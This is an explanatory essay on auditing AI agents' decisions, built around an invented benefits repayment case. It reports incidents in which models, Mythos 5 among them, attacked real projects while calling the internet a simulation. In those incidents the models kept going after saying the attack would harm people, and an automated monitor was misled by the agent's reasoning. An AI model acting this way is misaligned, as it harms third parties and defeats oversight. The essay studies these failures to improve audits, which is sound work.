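Models generate text partly at random, so the same file can lead to different decisions. Suppose the invented agent would send the claimant a demand 60% of the time, whether or not her file contains the utility bill. Auditors who remove the bill and replay the case once have a 40% chance of seeing no demand, and could then easily conclude that the bill had caused the original one. Reusing the original random seed doesn't solve this. A replay that reproduces the demand suggests that the record is complete, but it doesn't show how often the agent would make the same decision.

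The internal research model's original run would have misled a reader in the same way. The model recognised a real company and stopped, which seems reassuring, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point, each up to 10 actions long. It may still have been likely to stop eventually. If every further stretch of 10 actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 200 actions about 68% of the time. But it might never have stopped if a run that continues once tends to keep continuing. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

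An audit needs more replays to detect a smaller effect. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a demand rate of 90% from one of 60% takes about 30 replays of each version of the file, and distinguishing 90% from 80% takes about 200. This is practical for a short benefits decision, but the runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted 10 to 34 hours, so the investigators mostly replayed a few steps from selected points.

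Removing one piece of evidence at a time can also give the wrong answer. If the address record and the bill would each have been enough for a demand, removing either one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Auditors should also test removing them together.

Sometimes nobody can replay a decision, because suppliers retire old models and an agency that rents one usually has no copy. A newer model from the same company is a poor substitute, because its replays show how the newer model behaves rather than the original. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it held back in about 23% of replays, whereas Claude Opus 5, a later model, held back every time. But in the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back.

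Changed tools cause a milder version of the problem. If the agency has since updated its address database, the auditors can give the agent the search results from the original record. But if the agent runs a search it did not run the first time, someone has to invent the results. Auditors can learn less about the original decision as the replay departs further from the record.

### Showing one piece of evidence to a fresh copy

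Investigators can also test how the agent interpreted its evidence by showing a single item from the record to a fresh copy of the same model, with no memory of the run. Anthropic did this with every tool result that Mythos 5 had received, and asked each copy whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classed 79% as probably real. During the incident, the model clearly identified incoming evidence as real in its trace only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation for 72% of its actions and took no position for the rest.

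Fresh copies of the internal research model classed 66% of the evidence from its long deliberation as real, while the model itself had classed 31% as real in the original trace. Both models could evidently recognise signs of a real internet when they saw them outside the run.

The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because the copies had to answer a question that the agents could ignore in their original traces. Leaving out the actions on which Mythos 5 took no position makes little difference, though, because it would still have chosen "real" only about one time in 70. A better defence is that the agent, unlike the copies, had been told in its instructions that there was no internet access, so it had good grounds to discount a single odd sign.

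Mythos 5 did not have good grounds to discount hundreds of signs that it was on the real internet. Suppose the starting odds were 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each sign was twice as likely on the real internet. Seven independent signs would then bring the odds to 128 to 99 in favour of the real internet. The signs in the transcript overlapped, so it would have taken more than seven, but a fair reasoner would have moved towards "real" as they accumulated, while Mythos 5 moved towards "simulation".

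In the repayment case, auditors could give a fresh copy of the agent only the utility bill and ask how strongly it shows that two people live together now. If the copy rates the bill as weak evidence but the original trace describes it as strong, something earlier in the run probably affected how the agent read it. Agreement would be less informative, since the copy has the same blind spots as the agent.

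### Measuring activity inside the model

The remaining test examines the model's activations, the large sets of numbers it uses to represent information as it works, rather than its words. Anthropic used two tools to try to translate them. One writes a paragraph describing what an activation seems to represent, and the other measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

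The results suggest that Mythos 5 may have had doubts, which it did not write down, about whether the environment was a simulation. In sentences that called the environment a simulation, activations associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in comparable text. The trace explicitly mentioned a simulation for 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%) a translated description presented the environment as real.

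Anthropic treats the tool's descriptions as weak evidence because they can be fabricated. They can also be accurate but uninformative. In 4% of 2,430 follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 denied causing harm, the tool repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". The model was writing an argument for continuing, so the phrase might describe that text without revealing a hidden motive.

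For the internal research model, the investigators found such signals in 10 of 210 answers in which it promised not to attack real targets but continued its task. They found none in answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. However, there were at most 15 answers of this second kind for this question. Even if the signals were equally common in both groups, the chance of finding none in 15 answers would be nearly half.

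These measurements require access to the model's internals, which few auditors have. For now, their results can justify a closer look at a case, but they are too uncertain to support a finding about an agent's motive.

### A monitor that accepted the agent's reasoning

Misleading reasoning can also defeat automated review. The monitor that reviewed Mythos 5's actions was itself a Claude model, instructed to check transcripts for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. It overlooked almost all of the actions until investigators removed the reasoning from the transcripts.

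If the trace is hidden from every monitor, they can miss harm, as the internal research model's incident shows. Anthropic's monitor caught that incident only because the model had identified the harm in its trace. When the monitor was given just the instructions, actions and tool results, it did not flag the incident, perhaps because the actions alone did not show that anyone had come to harm. The trace was the best evidence in this incident but the main source of error in another, and an auditor can't know beforehand which kind of case a file contains.

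### AISI's replays of its own incident

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (23 October 2026) describes a similar investigation of the July incident in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. Järviniemi and colleagues returned to the moment before the submission and edited the summary the agent was working from. Their 16 edits suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, or that the internet was real. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no edits to all 16. Separately, they asked the model at each level whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

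After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 edits in place, it still prepared or attempted an attack in all 25 replays, which gives 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 89%. Adding a section that explicitly told the agent not to attack reduced the number to three in 25. The prohibition therefore stopped the agent in most replays, which the facts in the edits had not done, although three in 25 is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 31%.

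Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions, but the number that did depended on the question. Six of seven models often continued in situations where they had said an attack would harm real people. The gap was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

The experiment shows that Mythos 5 could reach the right answer when asked directly. It does not show whether the model reached that answer while working on the task, so it does not establish that the model knew it was harming someone. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about its training to test this.

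The results are also limited because the replays were simulations, and models sometimes suspected this. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it did so too often. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but its traces more often mentioned that its alignment might be being tested, so its restraint might not carry over to real work. However, a statement in a trace that the world is a simulation is poor evidence that it is one. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, which was real work.

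They also tested eight models in 100 other simulated exercises and examined why some attacks never happened. Opus 5 and several others mostly gave scope or harm as the reason, whereas Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. A harmless outcome can therefore follow from a decision that would have caused harm if acting had been easier. The same could be true of the invented agency's 16,000 claims that ended without a demand.

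Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The two investigations support the same conclusion, but the teams shared and discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

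### Reporting three separate findings

Anthropic's July report mistakenly treated what the models wrote as a finding about why they acted. Auditors can avoid this mistake by reporting separately what the trace contains, what the tests support, and what remains unknown about motive.

In the Mythos 5 incident described in Anthropic's assessment, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. The tests support the conclusion that it read the evidence one-sidedly, and that signs of a real internet changed what it wrote but did not deter it until a statement left no doubt that the internet was real. It is unknown whether the model had doubts it did not write down, or why its reasoning leaned towards continuing. Anthropic looked for a cause in the model's training and found no single one.

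The same form works for the repayment demand. Suppose the auditors in the invented case run the agent 40 times on each version of the claimant's file.

| Version of the file | Demands in 40 replays |
|---|---|
| Original | 36 |
| Without the utility bill | 35 |
| Without the address record | 9 |
| With the three probabilities in the trace lowered to 0.5 | 34 |

The auditors would report that the agent cited both the address record and the bill, and gave probabilities of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70. They would also report that the address record largely produced the demand. The bill and the written probabilities made no detectable difference, although 40 replays could miss a small one. The auditors would add that they don't know why the agent treats an address match as nearly sufficient. The cause might be the model's training or a line in the agency's instructions.

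The agency can act before anyone answers that last question. An address match appears to trigger demands almost regardless of the other evidence, so the agency can suspend demands based on a match and reopen the file of everyone who received such a demand.

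## What a probability of a legal conclusion means

Replays may show that the address record produced the demand in the invented case, but they can't show whether the claimant owes the money, which is partly a question of law. The agent put the probability that the law would count the pair as a couple at 0.80. Before auditors can check that figure, they have to know what it is a probability of. Someone who is "80% sure" about whether a demand was lawful could mean any of four things:

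1. The facts occurred: the man really lived in the claimant's home during the months in dispute.
2. The rule has a certain meaning: for instance, two people can be a couple even if they keep their money separate.
3. The rule covers these facts: a man who sleeps there four nights a week and pays one bill counts as a partner.
4. A court would so hold: if the claimant appealed, a tribunal would uphold the demand.

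An agent may be good at one of these questions and poor at another. In *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) regard finding the right rule and applying it to the facts as the hardest parts of legal reasoning, and they treat weighing the evidence as a separate task. They point out that fine-tuning a model on statutes doesn't help it work out whether someone was in a particular place at a particular time.

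### How a merged figure misleads

Suppose the agent gives each of 1,000 demands a well-calibrated 0.80 probability of being correct. On average, 200 demands will be wrong, whatever the doubt is about. If the doubt is about the facts of each case, and the cases are independent, the number of wrong demands will almost certainly fall between 160 and 240, and the auditors will have to search the files to find them. If the doubt is about the meaning of a rule on which every demand relies, there is an 80% chance that none of them is wrong and a 20% chance that all 1,000 are. Checking more files won't settle what the rule means, but a single court ruling could. Robodebt failed in this second way, because the policy itself was unlawful.

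If the figure is a prediction of how tribunals would rule, about 200 would win if all the claimants appealed, and which ones won might depend on who heard each case.

In a concurring opinion in *Microsoft Corp. v. i4i Ltd. Partnership*, a 2011 U.S. Supreme Court patent case, Justice Breyer wrote that the standard of proof applies only to questions of fact. When a product first went on sale is a question of fact, but whether the established facts make an invention "non-obvious" is a question of law, so the standard does not apply. Breyer suggested having juries answer specific factual questions to show which findings a verdict depends on.

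Auditors can ask an agent or a human reviewer to split their figures in the same way. This is especially important for the 0.70 for whether the claimant should have known to report her partner, because it combines a question of fact with a judgment about a legal standard. The factual question is whether the agency's letter about reporting changes reached her. Another phone call won't settle the legal question of whether someone who had read the letter should have realised that it applied to her.

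### Whether a legal proposition can have a probability

It is fairly clear what it means to be 80% sure that a man lived somewhere or that a tribunal will rule a certain way, but much less clear what it means to be 80% sure that a rule has a certain meaning or covers a given set of facts.

One answer is that these probabilities are also predictions. In *The Path of the Law*, an 1897 address, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised lawyers to look at the law like a bad man who cares nothing for principles but wants to know what the courts will do to him. He defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this view, 0.80 means that about 80 of 100 courts would count such a pair as a couple, and auditors can check the figure against decided cases.

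The predictive view suits a lawyer advising a client better than it suits an agency. If few claimants appeal, nearly every demand will stand, and an agent that predicts what will happen to its demands could truthfully give 0.95 to one that rests on a hopeless legal argument. Auditors should therefore ask what a tribunal would decide if the claimant appealed and argued her case properly. This prediction doesn't help the tribunal itself, which can't decide a case by forecasting its own decision.

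Holmes also warned that "you can give any conclusion a logical form". He thought the logic usually rests on a judgment about which of two competing policies matters more, and that the judge may not be aware of making it. So a reasoning trace that derives "couple" from the statute in five steps is poor evidence that the answer was certain.

In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) argues that a legal question can have a right answer even when lawyers can't agree on it. He imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid, and two men who sign a contract on a Sunday. The community and the legislators are divided over whether that is sacrilegious. Dworkin compares this to whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower. Historians are unsure, but Richard either did or didn't. If law is like this, 0.80 is a degree of belief in a particular answer, and the other 0.20 is the chance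 that the opposite answer is right. An auditor could then be 80% sure of one reading and still expect most tribunals to reject it.

Others think that the law sometimes contains no answer. A passage quoted by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2024) describes cases in which an official can reach only a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests, with no "uniquely correct answer". In such cases the probabilities of "couple" and "not a couple" need not add up to one. An auditor might put 0.50 on the first, 0.20 on the second, and 0.30 on the possibility that the law leaves the matter to the judge. Reading the 0.50 as an even chance that the demand was unlawful would be a serious mistake.

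Dworkin thought such gaps must be very rare in a developed legal system. He held that the right answer is part of the best justification of the settled law, which must fit past statutes and rulings and be sound as political morality. A gap would arise only if two readings tied on both counts. He admitted that he had not ruled out every argument for wider gaps. Capps (2025), in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, reports a broad consensus against Dworkin that law "runs out" fairly often, but tentatively concludes that it does not run out because of vagueness, silence or uncertainty.

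An audit can't settle this dispute, but it can avoid assuming an answer by accident. In *A Reply to Ronald Dworkin's Critique of Moral Skepticism*, Tormin describes Dworkin's point that someone who claims a question has no answer needs an argument for it, while someone who is merely unsure does not. Tormin replies that this demands more of the sceptic than of someone who claims there is an answer. Both were discussing morality, but the distinction is useful in an audit report. If reviewers report "we could not decide", the question needs more legal research. If they report "the law leaves this open", the agency needs to choose a policy and publish it. A third finding, "undecidable from the record", means that the evidence is missing.

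There is also no agreed level of confidence that a legal reading has to reach. Lawson, in *Linguistics and Legal Epistemology*, argues that people can prove claims about law much as they prove facts. If a statute means what the public understands by its words, then whether the public would call two people with separate money a couple is a question of fact, and a linguist could testify about it. Yet American courts rarely state how sure a judge must be of a reading, or who loses if the judge isn't sure enough of any reading. Lawson notes that they do this without trouble for foreign law, where the parties carry a burden of proof and call experts. Schaerer proposes an informal standard for domestic law too, of at least more likely than not for statutes and a higher level for constitutional rulings, because voters can't easily reverse them. An auditor who passes a reading because 0.80 is more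 than 0.50 is applying a test that courts use for facts.

### Standards of proof

The standard of proof is how strongly a party must establish a fact before a court treats it as proved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, people who interpret the standards as probabilities usually put them roughly as follows:

| Standard | Typical use | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
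| Balance of probabilities, or preponderance of the evidence | Most civil cases | Above 0.5 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Weighty civil cases, such as committing someone to hospital | About 0.75 to 0.8 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal cases | Above about 0.95 |

The same evidence can meet one standard of proof and fail another. A criminal court acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder, but the victims' families later won a civil case over the same killings. Courts often avoid expressing these standards as numbers, and some refuse to define reasonable doubt.

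Once a fact meets the standard of proof, the tribunal treats it as certain. In *In re B (Children)*, a 2008 decision of the House of Lords, Lord Hoffmann described a binary system "in which the only values are 0 and 1". If the tribunal cannot decide whether the fact occurred, the party with the burden of proof loses. A tribunal that accepts the agent's 0.85 would therefore proceed as if the man had certainly lived there. The agency's threshold for sending a demand, 0.80 in the invented case, is based on the consequences of error and is much stricter than the civil standard. In *In re S-B (Children)* (2009), Lady Hale explained that a past fact must be more likely than not, whereas a prediction about the future needs only a sufficient degree of likelihood.

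### Three likely steps and an unlikely conclusion

Suppose the agency has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities. The agent's 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70 are each above one half, but the probability that all three conditions hold is 0.476. The agency therefore wins if the tribunal tests each condition separately but loses if it tests the claim as a whole. Philosophers call this the conjunction paradox, and it goes back to a 1977 book by L. Jonathan Cohen.

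The auditors' own probability that the two lived together was 0.68 with an independent utility bill and 0.39 with a bill that mostly repeated the address record. The table shows how the probability is spread over the possible stories in each case.

| What happened | Agent's 0.85 | Auditors' 0.68 | Auditors' 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold, so she owes the money | 0.476 | 0.381 | 0.218 |
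| They were a couple in law, but she had no reason to know she should report it | 0.204 | 0.163 | 0.094 |
| They lived together, but were not a couple in law | 0.170 | 0.136 | 0.078 |
| They did not live together | 0.150 | 0.320 | 0.610 |

Testing each condition separately is simple, and common-law courts arguably accept the principle behind it, that a party who has proved A and has proved B has proved both. The agency would win with the agent's 0.85 or the auditors' 0.68 and lose only with 0.39. But very weak claims can succeed under this method. If three independent conditions each had a probability of 0.51, the whole claim would have a probability of only 0.13, and the claimant would still have to pay.

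Schwartz and Sober argue in *The Conjunction Problem* that the paradox matters little. A party must prove each element, but neither logic nor most jury instructions make that sufficient. Courts can also require the claim as a whole to meet the standard, in which case the agency would lose on all three sets of figures. Some philosophers reach a similar result by asking courts to assess the whole story against all the evidence from the start.

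Other replies compare the stories with each other instead of with a fixed threshold. Pardo and Allen argue that the story that best explains the evidence should win, an approach known as relative plausibility. In Cheng's probabilistic form of this approach, the claimant's opponent must beat each rival story taken singly. At 0.476, the agency's story is more than twice as likely as any other in the table. At 0.381, it still narrowly beats the story of living apart, which has a probability of 0.320. At 0.218, it clearly loses to a rival story with a probability of 0.610.

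The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Urbaniak with the objection that the rivals together can be more likely than the winner. With the agent's figures, the rivals' probabilities add up to 0.524. The result also depends on how finely someone divides the rivals. Suppose the 0.610 consists of three equally likely explanations: a former partner who never updated his details, a lodger, and a database error. Each then has a probability of about 0.203, and the agency wins with a claim that is 78% likely to be false.

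Dawid uses likelihood ratios instead of probabilities. Several independent testimonies together give more support than any one of them, so adding elements no longer seems to weaken a case. But Urbaniak shows that the combined ratio can still be lower than the separate ratios when the claim has several parts.

An agency deciding whether to send a demand should use the product of the separate probabilities, because it should care how many of the people it bills owe nothing. It isn't bound to copy a court's method. An audit report should still give the separate probabilities, because a tribunal may rely on them.

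The product can also differ sharply from the chance of winning. Suppose the 0.80 reflects only doubt about the law and the 0.70 only doubt about the facts. A tribunal would decide the legal point, not multiply by 0.80. If it ruled for the agency, the remaining factual claim would have a probability of 0.85 × 0.70, or 0.595, which is enough to win. So if the tribunal weighs the facts as the agent did, the agency has an 80% chance of winning even though the claimant probably owes nothing.

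### When the evidence is a rate for a group

A probability that meets the legal threshold may still not justify a verdict if it comes only from statistics about other people. In Cohen's best-known example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. There were no tickets, and nobody can identify who paid. The probability that a randomly chosen spectator did not pay is 501 in 1,000, just above one half. If any probability above one half were enough to win, the organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid, which most people find absurd.

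They disagree about why. One explanation is that there is suspiciously little evidence, and a court should expect more from a party that could have collected more. This explanation fits a benefits agency that could have telephoned the claimant better than it fits the rodeo, where no more evidence exists. Dahlman argues that if a spectator loses whether or not she paid, the verdict gives nobody an incentive to pay.

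Defenders of statistics reply that preferring other evidence is a prejudice. Eyewitnesses are often wrong, and courts believe them partly because of general experience with witnesses, which is also information about a group. This is a fair objection to drawing a sharp line between statistical and individual evidence. An address record concerns one claimant, but it counts as evidence only because of how often such records match for couples compared with other people.

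The objection matters for agents because they can easily find group rates. Suppose an agent discovers that 60% of claimants in one housing block who share an address with another adult live with a partner, and it sends a demand to all 50 claimants in that group. On average, 20 of them will receive a wrong demand, because the agent sends it whether or not the claimant lives with a partner.

A group rate also affects cases with individual evidence, because Bayes' rule needs a starting probability. The same address record and independent bill raise the probability to 45% for a claimant from a group with a starting rate of 2%, and to 82% for one from a group with a rate of 10%. Only the second claimant is above the civil standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many see this as unfair to innocent members of the second group, who run a higher risk of losing because of the group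 they belong to.

There isn't always one correct group, either. When American prosecutors tried to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled on earlier trips, their expert used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers arrested at the same airport. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and figures for toll collectors would have given a very different answer. Toll collectors were obviously the wrong group, but when an agent has to choose between claimants of the same age and claimants in the same street, neither group is obviously wrong.

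Dropping the starting rate would be worse, since an agent that ignores how few claimants live with a partner will give too much weight to every address match. The agency can use group rates to select claims for a closer look, and require evidence about the particular claimant before it demands money. Auditors can test this by asking whether the agent would have reached the same finding if she had lived alone. If it would have, the demand is based on group rates.

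### Turning a predicted ruling into a decision

No one can work out how to decide a case from a prediction alone of what courts would do, even a perfectly accurate one. In *Problems with Probability*, Casey and Niblett examine this problem for courts that might use AI to clear their backlogs. They aren't hostile to such tools in general, as Niblett co-founded a company that applies machine learning to tax and employment law.

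For questions of fact, they accept the rule of choosing whatever is more likely than not. If 80 of 100 balls are black and 20 are white, someone who guesses "black" every time is right 80 times, while someone who guesses "black" for 80 balls chosen at random and "white" for the rest is right only about 68 times. Each ball has a true colour, so the first method makes fewer errors.

Predicted rulings are different, in their view, because there is no true colour to find. Take 100 invented disputes over £1,000, in which a model correctly predicts an 80% chance that a tribunal would uphold the demand, and another 100 in which the chance is 3%. Their options would work out like this:

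| Method | 100 claimants at 80% | 100 claimants at 3% | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribunal decides without the model | About 80 pay £1,000 | About 3 pay £1,000 | Delay and cost |
| Claimant loses if the chance is above 50% | All pay £1,000 | Nobody pays | About 20 people lose cases they would have won |
| Payment in proportion to the chance | All pay £800 | All pay £30 | People with almost no liability still pay |
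| Lottery at the predicted odds | 80, drawn by lot, pay £1,000 | 3, drawn by lot, pay £1,000 | Identical cases end differently by pure chance |
| Model decides only below 5% or above 95% | Tribunal decides | Nobody pays | The limits are arbitrary, and a judge would have decided a few cases differently |
| Model only advises | Tribunal decides | Tribunal decides | Little time saved, and the advice may reinforce a judge's biases |

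The 50% rule also changes out-of-court settlements. Two parties who agree that the chance is 80% would now settle for around £800, but for nearly £1,000 under the rule. The agency would get nothing at 49% and almost everything at 51%, so the parties would dispute which model to use.

Casey and Niblett conclude that no method is obviously correct. Dworkin's view that the law has one right answer would weaken their case against the 50% rule. If he is right and the 100 disputes are alike, either the 80 rulings for the agency or the 20 against it are mistaken, and deciding them all the same way could remove errors. But the disputes may differ in ways the model can't detect, in which case some of the 20 parties who beat the agency deserved to win. Auditors can look for such differences by reading the rulings that went against the prediction.

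If the doubt is about what a rule means, the agency can take one case to a court whose ruling will bind the others, and hold back similar demands until the court decides. It then doesn't have to convert the prediction.

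## Measuring and reporting confidence in a legal conclusion

If a tribunal rejects the repayment demand in the invented case, its ruling won't show that the agent was wrong to give its legal conclusion a probability of 0.80, because one in five conclusions with that probability should fail. To test the agent's confidence, auditors need a large number of conclusions whose outcomes they know.

### Scoring an agent against later rulings

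Suppose tribunals have ruled on 200 of the invented agency's demands. For each demand, the auditors look up the probability the agent gave before the ruling that a tribunal would uphold it. They group the demands by that probability and, for each group, compare it with the share that tribunals upheld.

| Average stated probability | Demands | Upheld | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 40 | 25 | 63% |
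| 0.75 | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| 0.85 | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 30 | 75% |

This agent is overconfident, and its overconfidence grows with its stated confidence. Its expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of demands in each group, is 0.115. Chance could explain part of the gap, since 42 out of 60 is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 80%, but the auditors can still be fairly sure that 0.85 is too high.

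Good calibration isn't enough. An agent that gave every demand a probability of 0.685, the share upheld overall, would be perfectly calibrated on these cases but wouldn't distinguish strong demands from weak ones. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, rewards both calibration and the ability to make that distinction. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the tribunal upholds the demand and 0 if it rejects it, so a perfect score is 0.

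| Demand | Stated probability | Ruling | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | Upheld | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.85 | Upheld | 0.0225 |
| C | 0.80 | Rejected | 0.6400 |
| D | 0.70 | Upheld | 0.0900 |
| E | 0.60 | Rejected | 0.3600 |

The squared errors add up to 1.115, so the Brier score over the five cases is 0.223. An agent that gave 0.50 every time would have scored 0.25, so this one did only slightly better. Five cases are far too few to judge the agent, because demand C alone accounts for more than half the total.

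An agent that exaggerates its confidence gets a worse average Brier score, where lower is better. If tribunals uphold 70% of a certain kind of demand, an agent that states a 0.70 probability of success each time will average 0.21, and one that states 1.00 will average 0.30.

### Why rulings are a biased yardstick

Most decisions never reach a judge, and the ones that do are not representative. Suppose a well-calibrated agent assigns 0.90 confidence to each of 1,000 demands for money, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. If 5% of the claimants who owe the money appeal, and 30% of those who don't owe it, the tribunal hears 45 correct demands and 30 incorrect ones. Even if it decides every case correctly, it upholds only 60% of them, which makes the agent look badly overconfident.

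The bias can also make the agent look better than it is. If the agency quietly drops 20 of the 30 unsound demands as soon as the claimants appeal, the tribunal upholds 45 of the remaining 55, or 82%. Auditors who don't know how many cases the agency dropped can't tell how far to correct the figure.

A better test would use a random sample of all demands, including the uncontested ones. Experienced tribunal members could decide these cases on the full file, without seeing the agent's probability. This is expensive, and a mock ruling lacks the claimant's own testimony, but the sample isn't limited to people who had the energy to appeal.

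Judges also disagree with each other. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) counted roughly 13,000 US federal appeals since 1950 in which one of three judges dissented, even after excluding very short cases, very long ones and those based on state law. Casey and Niblett point out that some of the uncertainty in a predicted ruling may reflect which judge hears the case. If 80 of 100 judges would uphold a demand, the best possible forecast is 0.80, and its expected Brier score is 0.16. No forecaster could expect a score of zero, so the auditors should compare the agent with human specialists who forecast the same cases.

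### Calibration on legal questions

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026) tested whether language models answer "none of these" when none of the available answers is right. The models read 5,314 excerpts from US court opinions, each citing an earlier case, and had to pick what that case had decided from five candidates or answer "none of these". In 1,670 excerpts, Demir had replaced the correct candidate with a similar one from another case. GPT-6 Luna picked a candidate in 67% of these and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate of the six ordinary language models, at 38%.

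Demir used inexpensive models at their lowest reasoning setting, so stronger ones may do better. But the situation is realistic, because an agent whose legal database lacks the one ruling that governs a claim could likewise cite the nearest match.

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three consumer systems 60 anonymised disputes in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence score out of 10. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 6.7% of cases, while Perplexity did so in 15% and Meta AI in 31.7%. The prompt told each system to act as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, which may have inflated the scores. All three did worse on the ten cases about a 2018 change in the law, with accuracies of 70%, 60% and 50%.

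Cases under old law seem to be harder still. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (August 2026), nine model configurations all scored above 70% on cases governed by the new version of a statute and below 25% on cases governed by the old one. The newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families also did worse on the old law. This is a serious problem for repayment demands, which concern past months or years and are normally governed by the law in force at that time. An agent could be well calibrated on current claims and poorly calibrated on repayment demands, so the auditors should score the two groups separately.

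Research outside law gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models become more accurate. In July, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Brier scores of 15 leading models on 200 unpublished questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study from May, found that models, like people, were overconfident on average.

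Auditors who build their own test from published rulings have to watch for memorised answers. When Demir showed the strongest models only a case's citation, they picked the right holding about three times in four. Removing names and citations from the case excerpts lowered accuracy by at most 5.7 percentage points, so the models didn't depend on recognising the case. Rulings issued after the agent's training ended are still the safest material for a test.

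### Asking the same question again

Auditors can test an agent's stability without rulings. They ask the same question again, or reword it without changing its meaning, and see whether the answer changes.

*Not Self-Decidable* (October 2026) measured how often models changed their own answers when classifying criteria. Anthropic's Opus did so 33% of the time on borderline criteria and 5% of the time on clear ones. The criteria were not legal ones, but "living together as a couple" is a good example of a criterion with many borderline cases.

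A change in the model can also alter its answer. In July, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reported tests on eligibility and insurance rules, which are closer to the invented agency's work. Leading models got every scenario right under one rule with several routes to qualifying, but failed on exceptions within exceptions. In the March tests, no model declared an ineligible applicant eligible, so the errors affected people who should have qualified. Some results did not repeat six weeks later with the same prompt. The paper promotes its own rules engine as the remedy, which calls for some caution, but an agency would be wise to repeat its calibration test whenever the supplier updates the model.

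A counter-argument can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. *Who Flips?* (June 2026) tested seven leading models and found that they differed widely in how often this happened, even when their accuracy was similar. They did this more often when the counter-argument was attributed to them. An agent's response to an auditor who asks "are you sure?" may therefore depend more on how easily the agent is swayed than on whether its legal conclusion is correct.

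The most detailed study of wording is an older one, *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes. Each dispute was worded nine ways, such as "is John covered?" and "is John not covered?". Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgment in all nine wordings. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as one that asks whether you disagree that John is not covered. Most of the models were also small, and one dated from 2019. A follow-up by Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 was fairly robust to rewording when it reasoned first.

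A model can give different answers to an identical legal question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme turned 500 of the split appeals into short summaries, with the best arguments for each side, and asked three models 20 times who should win. Even with settings meant to make the answers repeatable, Claude 3.5 gave both answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them; the models had weighed the same arguments differently, much as the judges had.

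These models are from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. The test is cheap enough for an agency to run on its own agent now.

### Comparisons with ordinary readers and judges

For some questions of interpretation, a survey can replace the ruling. American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand the words of a statute or contract. Judge Kevin Newsom consulted ChatGPT on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping".

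Purushothama and colleagues compared the answers of the models they tested with those of more than 1,300 people, about 30 for each dispute. GPT-4 came closest. With the most favourable probability cut-off, its answers matched the majority's in 83% of disputes, but always answering "covered" would have matched in 61%. In one dispute, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins the walls. Her policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 gave a high probability that she was covered, but only 17% of people agreed. In the follow-up, GPT-5 still did not agree well with human readers.

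Models' judgments may not reflect disagreement among people. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (May 2026) had 26 models mark essays from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules gave no answer, none of the models reproduced the reading that a minority of human examiners preferred. Agreement among three leading models was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.36 among the human examiners. Anyone who took the models' agreement as a probability would have missed a dispute among qualified people.

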